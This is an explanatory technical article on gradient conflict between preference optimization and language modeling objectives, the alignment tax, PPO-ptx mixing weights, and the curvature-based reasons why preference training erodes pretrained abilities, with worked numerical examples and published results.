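# Gradient conflict between preference optimization and language modeling objectives

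## The two objectives, their gradients and the alignment tax

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, which gives it most of its knowledge and skill, and then train it further to give answers that people prefer. In the second stage, the model can lose some of what it learned in the first, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. One remedy is to continue some text prediction during the second stage. Training then has two objectives, and a parameter change that improves one may worsen the other, a problem known as gradient conflict.

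### The training objectives

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The *language modeling loss* is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the token that in fact comes next. For a text of T tokens and a model with parameters θ:

L_LM(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

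A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. Training lowers the loss by moving probability onto the tokens that real text contains. Pretraining does this over a very large general corpus, mostly web pages and books, and the loss on such text is called *pretraining loss*.

A model with a low pretraining loss is good at continuing documents, but a good continuation is not necessarily a useful answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Given a prompt in French asking for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more writing assignments, which could plausibly come next on a web page.

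The usual first correction is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which people write good answers to a set of prompts and developers continue training the model on those answers. SFT is still language modeling, with the same formula as above but a small, specialized corpus. Several studies of gradient conflict use the SFT loss as one of their two objectives. It can't replace the pretraining loss, however, because a model can get better at predicting the demonstrations while getting worse at predicting other text.

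Comparing two answers is often easier than writing a good one, and *preference optimization* works from such comparisons. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labelers rank several responses to a prompt x. Developers then fit a *reward model*, a network that gives each prompt-response pair a single number r(x, y), so that the preferred response y_w scores higher than the rejected response y_l. The standard Bradley-Terry model links scores to choices by making the probability that people prefer one response depend only on the difference between the two rewards. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 2 gives it an 88% chance.

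Next the language model writes responses of its own, the reward model scores them, and training raises the expected score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x))

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y, and π_ref is a frozen reference, normally the SFT model that training started from. The second term is the *KL penalty*, weighted by β. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over the model's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. Without the penalty, the model could produce responses unlike any that the reward model saw in training, where high scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Because the model's output consists of discrete tokens,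 developers cannot differentiate this objective directly. They use a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which estimates a gradient from sampled responses and limits how far each update can move the model.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues first solved the RLHF objective on paper. For any given reward, the best policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by exp(r/β). Solving that equation for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Since Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

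L_DPO(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)) ) ]

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. When training starts from the reference model, both log-ratios are initially zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one, so the DPO gradient has one part that raises the preferred response's probability and another that lowers the rejected one's. DPO is simpler than classic RLHF and uses less memory. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) count two models in memory for DPO and four for classic RLHF in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. Standard DPO also trains on a fixed set of comparisons, whereas RLHF generates new responses during training.

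Neither formula includes pretraining text. The KL penalty partly protects old abilities, but it compares the two models only on responses to the prompts used in preference training. A model could stay close to its reference on those prompts and still drift from it on French translation or encyclopedia text. One remedy is to add the language modeling loss on pretraining text, multiplied by a *mixing weight* γ, as Ouyang and colleagues did in the method they named PPO-ptx.

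### The alignment tax

Alignment means making an AI system act as people intend, and "tax" at first referred to any added burden of doing so. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that an aligned system would take longer to develop because it would need extra code and testing. According to Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax*, the earliest known use of the term was in an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky and described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

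The blog essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* later split this notion into performance taxes, development taxes (labor, computing power, payment for human feedback) and time-to-deployment taxes. Gradient conflict relates to the performance tax, which the essay proposes measuring in computing power. For example, if the aligned model must always generate two answers and keep the better one to match the unaligned model, the tax is 100%. Researchers nearly always report a drop in benchmark scores instead.

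Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, were early to measure such a drop in language models. Before each task, they added a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of 14 example conversations between a person and a helpful assistant. On two tests of Python programming, the smaller models did markedly worse with the prompt, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. They headed the passage "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", which allows for gains as well as losses. Prompting is a mild intervention that leaves the parameters unchanged, so their result does not show how preference training affects them, and they warned that stronger interventions might reduce performance more.

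Ouyang and colleagues extended the term "alignment tax" to RLHF to describe performance drops relative to GPT-3 in question answering, reading comprehension and translation. They argued that the tax matters in practice because it gives people an incentive to use models that are more capable but less aligned.

Later papers also use the term "alignment tax" but measure it from different baselines. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compares the model after RLHF with the same model after instruction tuning, a form of SFT. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax as the pretrained model's score minus the score after safety training, although the models in its experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, had already been through other post-training. If a model scored 60 after pretraining, 57 after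 SFT and 55 after RLHF, its tax would be 5 points relative to the pretrained model but 2 points relative to the SFT model. A remedy applied only during RLHF could recover at most 2 points, unless it also repaired damage from SFT.

The alignment tax also varies by task, so one number cannot describe it. Lin and colleagues trained OpenLLaMA-3B on preferences for helpful and harmless answers. They used rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model on the best-scoring of several responses to each prompt. As the reward rose, performance on translation and reading comprehension fell steadily, while performance on common-sense question answering improved before it fell. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports that reasoning models recall structured knowledge better than the base models they came from. That comparison does not cover chatbots tuned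 to human preferences, but it is another reason not to treat the tax as a uniform loss.

Pretraining loss and benchmark scores measure different things. The loss averages over every token of general text, including its style and phrasing, while a benchmark counts correct answers to particular questions. A model trained to write like an assistant will probably assign a lower probability to an angry forum post than it did before, which raises its loss on that post even if it has lost no factual knowledge. A model can also lose benchmark points without losing knowledge, if it words a correct answer differently from the expected one. Askell and colleagues found that formatting details changed scores on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, by far more than their alignment prompt did.

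A count of correct answers has no useful gradient, so gradient-based methods need a substitute for benchmark scores. Sun and colleagues use a differentiable loss on small sets of general-ability data, covering skills such as reasoning and coding, and try to keep that loss from rising. They have to test separately whether the benchmark scores hold up. They also call gradient interference only one source of the tax, alongside poor data, a badly specified objective, excessive refusals, optimizer settings and the sensitivity of the benchmarks themselves.

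### When a step for one loss harms the other

A model's parameters are a list of numbers, billions of them in current systems, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. The *gradient* of a loss at that point, written ∇L, lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter increases, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Its negative is the *descent direction*, along which a small step lowers the loss fastest. Let d_pref be the descent direction of the preference loss, which for RLHF is the negative of the objective above, and let d_LM be that of the language modeling loss.

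The *dot product* of two such lists, written ⟨a, b⟩, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing it by the product of their lengths gives the *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they are opposite. The two measures always have the same sign. The cosine depends only on the gradients' directions, while the size of the dot product also grows with their lengths, and so with the size of the effect.

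Why the sign matters follows from the first-order expansion, which approximates a loss near the current point by a flat slope. For a small change Δ in the parameters:

L_LM(θ + Δ) ≈ L_LM(θ) + ⟨∇L_LM(θ), Δ⟩

Suppose the change is a step of size η for the preference loss alone, so that Δ = η d_pref. Since ∇L_LM = −d_LM, the language modeling loss changes by about −η⟨d_LM, d_pref⟩. If the dot product is positive, this loss falls, so preference training also improves language modeling. If it is zero, the loss does not change to first order. If it is negative, the loss rises, which is called *gradient conflict*. The sign of the dot product also determines whether a step for language modeling raises the preference loss. Sun and colleagues use the same expansion for a safety loss and losses on general-ability data.

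The approximation holds for small steps because the terms it leaves out grow with the square of the step size. Over thousands of steps, the model can move far enough that the gradients become quite different. Common optimizers such as Adam also rescale each entry of the gradient, so the actual update does not point exactly along d_pref.

Two parameters are enough for an example. Let d_pref = (1, 0) and d_LM = (−1, 2). The dot product is 1·(−1) + 0·2 = −1. The lengths are 1 and √5, about 2.24, so the cosine is about −0.45. The directions conflict, without being opposites. For a step size of 0.01, the first-order changes are these:

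| Direction of the step | Change in preference loss | Change in language modeling loss |
|---|---|---|
| d_pref = (1, 0) | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| d_LM = (−1, 2) | +0.01 | −0.05 |
| d_pref + d_LM = (0, 2) | 0 | −0.04 |
| d_pref + ½ d_LM = (0.5, 1) | −0.005 | −0.015 |

The plain sum improves the language modeling loss but leaves the preference loss unchanged. The last row, with a mixing weight of γ = 0.5, improves both losses, as does any γ between 0.2 and 1 in this example. A developer who added the two losses with equal weight would see preference training stall at this point and might well blame the gradient conflict. But a negative dot product only shows that a step on one objective alone worsens the other, and a weighted sum of the two can still improve both.

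If neither gradient is zero and the two descent directions are not exact opposites, some small step reduces both losses. If the directions are exact opposites, any small step that reduces one loss increases the other. On the *Pareto front*, the set of outcomes at which no objective can improve without another getting worse, the descent directions have a cosine of −1 unless one of the gradients is zero. A model with a cosine of −0.45 in the middle of training has therefore not reached the front, and that cosine is a poor guide to how much language modeling ability the finished model will lose. Researchers can also draw a front from finished models, as Lin and colleagues do when they plot reward against benchmark scores for many settings of each method.

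This raises two questions. The first is whether the gradients of preference optimization and language modeling conflict during training, and if so, how often and how strongly. The second is whether a method that responds to the conflict at each step produces a better model than a well-chosen fixed mixing weight γ. A fair comparison requires training models at several values of γ, since any single value might be a poor choice. The results form a tradeoff curve between reward and language modeling ability, and a method that handles conflict has to land beyond that curve, with more reward for the same language modeling ability or more language modeling ability for the same reward.

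## Adding pretraining loss at a fixed weight

OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models with PPO-ptx, which puts both objectives into one formula. Ouyang and colleagues train the model to

maximize E[r(x, y) − β log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))] + γ · E[log π_θ(z)]

The first expectation is the usual RLHF objective, taken over prompts x and the model's own responses y. The second is taken over texts z from GPT-3's pretraining data. Setting γ = 0 leaves ordinary PPO. Because γ is constant during training, PPO-ptx is an example of *scalarization*, which means minimizing a weighted sum of several losses with weights fixed in advance.

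### One update, step by step

Reinforcement learning starts from an SFT model that has already had some pretraining text mixed back in. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 for two passes over human demonstrations, with 10% pretraining data added. Training then proceeds in rounds. In each round the model answers 512 prompts, and each prompt with its response counts as one episode. The reward model scores the responses, and the KL penalty (β = 0.02) holds the model near its starting point. The training code splits the episodes at random into eight minibatches of 64, and each minibatch produces one update:

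1. PPO computes a gradient from the 64 episodes and stores it in a buffer.
2. The code computes the language modeling gradient on 512 pretraining examples, eight for every episode.
3. It multiplies this second gradient by γ = 27.8 and adds it to the buffer.
4. The Adam optimizer takes one step using the sum.

A full run of 256,000 episodes includes about 4,000 of these updates and uses about two million pretraining examples. Both gradients are computed at the same parameter values, so their order makes no difference. Before Adam rescales it, the update follows d_pref + γ d_LM, whatever the angle between the two directions.

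### What a weight of 27.8 means

γ multiplies the pretraining gradient, so its effect depends on how large that gradient was before scaling. Setting γ = 27.8 does not by itself make pretraining 28 times as important as human preferences.

The two objectives have different units. Language modeling loss measures log-probability, while the scale of the rewards comes from the reward model. If OpenAI had multiplied the rewards and β by ten, it would have needed a γ of 278 instead of 27.8 to keep the same balance. The effect of γ also depends on normalization. The formula sums log-probability over all the tokens in a text, but training code often averages it. For a text of 2,000 tokens, a weight of 27.8 on the average is the same as a weight of 0.0139 on the sum.

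The gradients also differ in size for a reason unrelated to units. GPT-3 had already been trained to lower the pretraining loss, so that loss's average gradient was probably small, whereas the model had not yet been trained on the reward. As a made-up example, if the preference gradient had length 1 and the pretraining gradient length 0.02, multiplying the second by 27.8 would bring it to 0.56, which is still smaller than the preference gradient.

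Using eight pretraining examples per episode does not increase the pretraining loss's weight beyond γ, provided that the code averages over examples. More text makes the gradient estimate less noisy. Ouyang and colleagues varied the ratio while holding γ constant. With four examples per episode, the pretraining loss often rose during training. With 32, labelers rated the outputs of preliminary runs higher, but training took several times as long. They chose eight as a compromise, which still took twice as long to train as plain PPO.

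### Sweeps of γ and of the KL penalty

OpenAI chose γ using two reading comprehension benchmarks on which plain PPO had lowered the scores. SQuADv2 includes questions whose answers are not in the passage, and DROP often requires counting or arithmetic. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, γ values of 20 and above reversed the regressions on both. The reward on validation prompts fell as γ rose, but only slightly at the values that restored the benchmark scores. A γ of 27.8 seemed to work well for models from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters, and the labelers' quality ratings varied little with the exact value.

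A stronger KL penalty, which needs no pretraining text, was not an adequate substitute for the pretraining loss. Ouyang and colleagues set γ to zero and raised β as high as 2.0, a hundred times its default, using the original GPT-3 as the reference model. The two benchmarks never fully recovered, and the reward dropped sharply at high β. Staying close to GPT-3 on customers' prompts was not enough to preserve these abilities. PPO-ptx still needs the penalty. When training included pretraining data, labelers rated models trained at β = 0 and β = 2 poorly, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

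The protection also weakened as training continued. When OpenAI trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for 512,000 episodes, twice the usual length, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. How well a given γ works therefore depends on the length of training.

### What PPO-ptx repaired and what it left

Adding pretraining loss partly restored the final scores of the 175-billion-parameter models. A "few-shot" prompt contains some solved examples, and a "zero-shot" prompt contains none.

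| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, few-shot (F1) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| SQuADv2, zero-shot (F1) | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| DROP, few-shot (F1) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| DROP, zero-shot (F1) | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| French to English, few-shot (BLEU) | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| French to English, zero-shot (BLEU) | 38.92 | 24.16 | 34.28 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot (% correct) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

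PPO-ptx beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation. Ouyang and colleagues write that it still lagged on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation, although the two were level on few-shot SQuADv2. PPO-ptx recovered about three quarters of the score that plain PPO had lost on few-shot translation, but only about 15% on zero-shot DROP. The pretraining term did not improve zero-shot SQuADv2 scores in the two smaller models. The 6-billion-parameter model scored 47.42 with plain PPO and 47.23 with PPO-ptx, compared with 58.66 for GPT-3.

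Part of the remaining gap may come from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) rather than reinforcement learning. OpenAI's separate SFT baseline, trained on demonstrations without pretraining text, scored only 15.79 on zero-shot DROP. The comparison is rough because the RL models started from a different SFT model, but it suggests that supervised training alone could cause most of this damage.

Adding pretraining data did not greatly change how often labelers preferred the model's answers, though the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse than plain PPO on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The drop was clearer on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With the standard question-and-answer prompt, the 1.3-billion-parameter model gave true answers 54.6% of the time after plain PPO but 29.7% after PPO-ptx, slightly below GPT-3's 31.2%. At 175 billion parameters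 the drop was much smaller, from 75.5% to 71.2%. Choosing γ based on two reading benchmarks and an average quality rating can miss a loss of this kind.

### Qwen and Kimi

Alibaba's Qwen team also combined PPO on a preference reward with language modeling on pretraining data. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports that too large a coefficient on the pretraining loss considerably impeded learning from the reward model, while too small a coefficient barely reduced the alignment tax. The team also found that the method needs far more pretraining data than PPO data, which is consistent with OpenAI's trouble at a ratio of four. The report gives no values for the coefficient, and another team could not have reused one without matching Qwen's reward scale and normalization.

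The two teams disagree about the KL penalty. With Qwen's reward model and β = 0.04, the penalty was enough to counteract the alignment tax on common-sense and reading comprehension benchmarks, but not on code and mathematics. OpenAI's penalty failed on reading comprehension even with far higher coefficients. Bai and colleagues at Qwen limit their result to "this specific reward model", which is sensible because the two teams' base models, prompts and benchmarks also differed.

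Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used a descendant of this term to train its trillion-parameter model, Kimi K2. The RL stage combined checkable tasks, such as mathematics and programming, with open-ended ones in which the model ranked its own answers against written criteria. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), Moonshot added an "auxiliary PTX loss" to prevent forgetting and avoid overfitting to the limited set of RL tasks. The loss is computed on hand-selected, high-quality samples rather than a random draw from the pretraining corpus. It is a form of *replay*, which means training on earlier data, or a substitute for it, while learning something new. Lin and colleagues compared replay with averaging the parameters of two models. Likelihood terms added to DPO usually apply to the preferred responses instead. Moonshot credits its PTX loss with substantially better generalization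 across domains, but publishes neither a coefficient nor a run without the term alongside that claim.

The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) includes no PTX term in the successor model's RL formula or the accompanying description. This is weak evidence that Moonshot dropped the term, because the formula printed for K2 also lacks it and only a separate paragraph mentions it. Both formulas include a penalty that limits how far the model moves from the previous policy, the version that generated the current answers. This penalty does not keep the model close to its state before RL, because many small moves can add up.

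### Reinforcement learning as language modeling

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test of adding pretraining text. The experiment combines pretraining loss with reinforcement learning that rewards correct solutions to puzzles, a checkable reward, rather than human preferences. It rests on the theoretical point that some reinforcement learning is itself language modeling, which bears on gradient conflict generally.

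Suppose that an answer earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let P_θ(x) be the model's chance of answering prompt x correctly, which is the sum of π_θ(y | x) over all right answers y. Differentiating its logarithm gives

∇ log P_θ(x) = Σ [π_θ(y | x)/P_θ(x)] · ∇ log π_θ(y | x), summed over right answers y

The fraction in brackets is the share of y among the model's right answers. A step up this gradient is therefore the same as a language modeling step on right answers the model generated itself. MaxRL follows this gradient. In practice, the model generates 16 answers to each prompt. If four are right, each gets a weight of 4 and the other twelve get zero. REINFORCE, an older RL method, fits the same right answers but gives more weight to prompts the model already solves often.

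Seen this way, pretraining text and RL answers are two sources of text under a single loss, and their shares of the tokens in a batch replace γ. Any conflict then arises because the two sources require different changes to the same parameters. The equivalence only partly holds for preference optimization, because a response can be better or worse without being right or wrong, and because DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses, while MaxRL gives wrong answers zero weight.

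### Adding pretraining text during puzzle training

Song and colleagues trained a model of 124 million parameters from scratch on 20 billion tokens, mostly from the web. They then used RL to train it on puzzles where it had to work out who lives on which floor of a tower from a list of clues. In the Base setting, each tower has eight or nine residents, and the Extended setting adds puzzles with ten or eleven. They mixed either 534 million or 2.14 billion tokens of worked puzzle solutions into the last part of pretraining. During RL, they added 8 or 32 worked solutions to the 512 answers from the model in each update. Combining the two settings, two pretraining mixtures and two amounts per update gave eight configurations.

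They trained each configuration with and without extra pretraining text, using two random seeds. The extra text had about 10% as many tokens as the worked solutions in the same update. If solutions and RL answers had similar lengths, the extra text made up less than 1% of the batch.

| Setting | Solutions per RL update | Solution tokens in pretraining | Pretraining loss without → with extra text | Benchmark average without → with extra text |
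|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8 | 534M | 2.570 → 2.542 | 41.66 → 42.13 |
| Base | 8 | 2.14B | 2.572 → 2.545 | 41.93 → 42.08 |
| Base | 32 | 534M | 2.575 → 2.535 | 41.65 → 41.98 |
| Base | 32 | 2.14B | 2.571 → 2.537 | 42.01 → 41.85 |
| Extended | 8 | 534M | 2.613 → 2.546 | 41.60 → 42.25 |
| Extended | 8 | 2.14B | 2.605 → 2.549 | 41.63 → 42.00 |
| Extended | 32 | 534M | 2.617 → 2.537 | 41.24 → 41.90 |
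| Extended | 32 | 2.14B | 2.601 → 2.539 | 41.67 → 41.95 |

The loss on held-out pretraining text fell in all eight configurations. It was 2.538 or 2.540 before RL, depending on the mixture, so the extra text removed nearly all of the increase caused by RL. The runs with 32 solutions per update also received about four times as much pretraining text, and each ended with a lower loss than the matching run with 8 solutions.

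The average over five general benchmarks rose in seven configurations, always by less than 0.7 percentage points. A model this small has little general ability for these benchmarks to measure. Before RL, it scored about 28% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing gives 25%.

Puzzle solving usually got worse with the extra text. The researchers measured accuracy on single attempts and the chance of at least one right answer in 16, and they also tested the Extended models on puzzles with twelve people. Only two of the 24 comparisons showed gains from the extra text. Both gains were small and occurred with the larger pretraining mixture and 32 solutions per update. All runs had the same number of RL updates, so the runs with extra text used, if anything, slightly more computation.

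Mixing had a far larger effect before RL began, when the two competing objectives were both language modeling losses. Models that saw the worked solutions alongside ordinary pretraining text kept a held-out loss of at most 2.540, compared with 2.537 for a model that never saw them. Training on the solutions alone after pretraining raised the loss to 4.135 in the mildest case, and to above 12 in the configuration that later did best at RL among models trained in separate stages. Before RL, the separately trained models were better at familiar puzzle types, but the best mixed models overtook them after RL, so a trade-off measured midway through training can disappear by the end.

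Song and colleagues also compared their single loss with a setup closer to PPO-ptx. In that setup, they averaged the RL loss and the loss on worked solutions separately and gave the second a fixed coefficient of 0.1, 0.5 or, in some runs, 1. The separate losses often did better in the Extended setting, while the single loss had the best overall results in Base and on the twelve-person puzzles. The best coefficient varied between configurations, so their results give less reason than OpenAI's to expect one value to carry over.

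They agree with OpenAI about the KL penalty. When they trained a 0.76-billion-parameter model with RL on mathematics, a stronger penalty limited the rise in held-out loss, but the strongest one substantially reduced mathematical performance. Adding 0.5% to 5% of general text and code brought the held-out loss below its starting value and barely changed mathematical accuracy, but it somewhat reduced programming accuracy. When they stopped adding this data halfway through training, programming accuracy improved and the held-out loss rose again.

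### Why a sweep cannot identify the cause

These experiments give good evidence of a trade-off. Raising γ lowered the reward in InstructGPT, too high a coefficient impeded preference learning in Qwen, and extra pretraining text usually reduced the small model's skill at puzzles. But the same results could arise even if the gradients did not conflict.

If the descent directions are perpendicular, with d_pref = (1, 0) and d_LM = (0, 1), and the optimizer's steps always have length 0.01, then each step lowers the preference loss by 0.01 at γ = 0, about 0.007 at γ = 1, and about 0.003 at γ = 3. After equal numbers of steps, a sweep would show preference learning getting worse as γ rises, even though the dot product is always zero. This happens only because the pretraining term takes up part of each step, so longer training could make up the difference. Adam can have a similar effect because it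 divides each entry of the combined gradient by that entry's recent typical size. A large, noisy pretraining term can therefore slow progress on preferences even when the two gradients are unrelated.

Noise alone can also raise a loss. When OpenAI used four pretraining examples per episode instead of eight, the pretraining loss often rose, even though γ and the average gradient at a given set of parameters were unchanged. A developer who saw only the rising loss might have blamed the preference objective.

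The small amount of web text in the puzzle experiment also doesn't show whether the decline in puzzle solving came from opposed gradient directions or from web text dominating the step. Less than 1% of the tokens could supply much more than 1% of the gradient. The model generated the RL answers itself and assigned high probability to most of their tokens, which tend to produce small gradients, whereas web text contains many tokens to which the model assigned low probability.

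Telling these explanations apart requires measuring the lengths of the two gradients and their dot product at the same parameters, averaged over enough data to reduce noise. PPO-ptx already computes both gradients for every update, so these measurements would mainly require extra memory to keep the gradients separate before adding them. Ouyang and colleagues reported benchmark scores, rewards and ratings, but no gradient angles.

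## Why the two gradients come to oppose each other

When preference training begins, a well-pretrained model's average language modeling gradient is close to zero, because pretraining has already brought the loss close to a minimum. The conflict develops later, as preference training moves the parameters away from where pretraining left them.

### A restoring force

Let θ₀ be the pretrained parameters and Δ the total change since then. Adding a second-order term to the first-order expansion brings in curvature:

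L_LM(θ₀ + Δ) ≈ L_LM(θ₀) + ⟨∇L_LM(θ₀), Δ⟩ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

H is the *Hessian*, the table of second derivatives, which describes how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter changes. At a minimum the gradient is zero and the curvature is zero or positive in every direction. After a displacement Δ, the gradient is therefore about HΔ, and the descent direction is

d_LM ≈ −HΔ

Like the restoring force of a spring, d_LM grows with the displacement Δ, but here the stiffness varies with direction. The dot product of d_LM with Δ is −ΔᵀHΔ, which is negative when the loss curves upward along Δ.

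The next preference step is likely, but not certain, to conflict with the language modeling objective. The dot product is now −d_prefᵀHΔ, which is negative as long as preference training continues in roughly the same direction. If the preference gradient reverses, for instance after overshooting, the two objectives can favor similar updates for a while.

This argument comes from research on continual learning, where a network learns tasks in sequence. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) assumes the first task's gradient is near zero once training on it has converged, so forgetting depends on the Hessian and the weight displacement. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) applies the same expansion to safety and capability tuning, and supports the assumption by inspecting losses and the size of gradient updates. The assumption is less accurate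 for preference optimization because supervised fine-tuning usually comes first and has already moved the model away from the pretraining minimum. Some conflict or agreement can therefore exist from the first preference step.

### Three tokens and one step

Suppose a model chooses the next token from A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which exactly match the tokens' frequencies in the text data. The model's parameters are the three *logits*, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. The reward is 1 for B and 0 for the others, so the expected reward equals B's probability.

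The descent direction of the language modeling loss on the logits is the data frequencies minus the model's probabilities, which is zero at first. For the reward, each entry of the direction is B's probability times a second factor, which is 1 minus B's probability for B itself and minus the token's own probability for A and C. After one policy-gradient step of size 1, both directions have changed:

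| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| d_LM before | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d_pref before | −0.150 | 0.210 | −0.060 |
| Probability after | 0.435 | 0.374 | 0.190 |
| d_LM after | 0.065 | −0.074 | 0.010 |
| d_pref after | −0.163 | 0.234 | −0.071 |

After a single step, the two directions have gone from no conflict to almost complete opposition, with a cosine of about −0.98. The language modeling loss has risen by 0.0127, close to the 0.0123 that the second-order term predicts.

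The starting language modeling gradient is zero when averaged over the data, but a training batch is only a sample. If a developer estimated this gradient from one token of text, that token would be A half the time and C a fifth of the time, and either one gives a negative dot product with d_pref. The developer would record a conflict in 70% of such measurements, although the true gradient is zero. In the other 30%, the token is B and the dot product is positive and larger, which brings the average to zero.

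### Text from other contexts

In the example, the reward and the text data push the probability of the same next token in opposite directions. But real pretraining text rarely contains the prompts used in preference training, so a reward for a polite answer to a customer affects the prediction of an encyclopedia article only because the model uses the same parameters for both.

A slightly larger example shows how much this weakens the interaction. Suppose training changes only the model's last layer, which computes logits from a vector of internal activations. The vectors for a customer's prompt and for a web page each have length 1, and their dot product is 0.1. In both contexts the model starts with the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which match the web text. A preference step on the prompt changes the web page's logits a tenth as much as the prompt's. The loss on the web page grows with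 the square of this change, so it rises only about 1% as much as before. After the step, the cosine between the two gradients is about −0.1.

If the dot product of the activations were −0.1, the web page's logits would move the opposite way, but the cosine would still be about −0.1, because the pretraining gradient that pulls them back would reverse too. Once the model has been at a pretraining minimum, almost any side effect on an unrelated context is therefore harmful, though each may be tiny. A real pretraining gradient averages over a vast number of contexts and involves every layer, so this account would lead us to expect a small negative cosine, which can accompany a steady loss of ability.

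### Damage without conflict

The first step in the three-token example raised the language modeling loss even though its dot product with d_LM was zero. The same can happen away from a minimum. For example, the loss ½(x² + y²) has gradient (1, 0) at the point (1, 0). A step of (0, 1) is perpendicular to this gradient, so the first-order change is zero, but the loss doubles from 0.5 to 1. If we instead take 100 steps of length 0.01, each perpendicular to the gradient at the current point, the loss rises by only 0.005. Avoiding conflict therefore protects the old loss well only when steps are small and the gradient is accurate and up to date.

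The damage from moving a given distance depends on curvature. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the rise in pretraining loss as half the squared distance moved times the curvature along that direction. They tested the formula on models with 60 million parameters, fine-tuned on computer code, so the two objectives were pretraining loss and supervised loss. The formula usually overestimated the damage. It was accurate for small fine-tuning learning rates and became less accurate as the rate grew, as expected of a local approximation.

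Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) favors flatter minima, where the loss has less curvature, by training a model to keep its loss low even when its parameters shift slightly. After a model was pretrained with SAM on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning it on code raised its pretraining loss by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a model pretrained the standard way and fine-tuned to the same loss. In a model with a billion parameters, a short SAM phase late in pretraining reduced the drop in benchmark scores by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics and by 35% after instruction tuning, but it did not help after fine-tuning on music data. So some of what developers attribute to conflicting objectives may depend on how they pretrained the model.

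Watts and colleagues did not test preference optimization, but the formula should still apply to it when updates are small, because the old loss depends only on where the parameters end up. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) uses this to compare backpropagation with training methods that estimate gradients from changes in the loss. The choice of optimizer can still matter because it can change where the parameters end up. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports less forgetting when supervised fine-tuning uses the same optimizer as pretraining, and attributes this to updates that better match the curvature around the pretrained model.

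### Opposed gradients at the best compromise

Suppose a developer minimizes L_pref + γL_LM and training reaches an interior optimum, meaning a point with finite parameters where the gradient of the sum is zero. There

d_pref + γ d_LM = 0, so d_pref = −γ d_LM

Unless both gradients are zero, they point in exactly opposite directions, and the preference gradient is γ times as long as the language modeling gradient. This holds for any positive γ and any two differentiable losses.

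In the three-token example with γ = 1, the optimum gives B a probability of √0.3, or about 0.548, and gives A and C about 0.323 and 0.129. Both directions can be computed from these numbers:

- d_pref = (−0.177, 0.248, −0.071)
- d_LM = (0.177, −0.248, 0.071)

The expected reward has risen from 0.30 to 0.55 and the language modeling loss from 1.03 to 1.15. The model has reached the Pareto front, where the developer's choice of γ sets the trade-off rate between reward and language modeling loss, so the higher loss is not a sign that training has gone wrong. Without the language modeling term, training would keep pushing B's probability toward 1.

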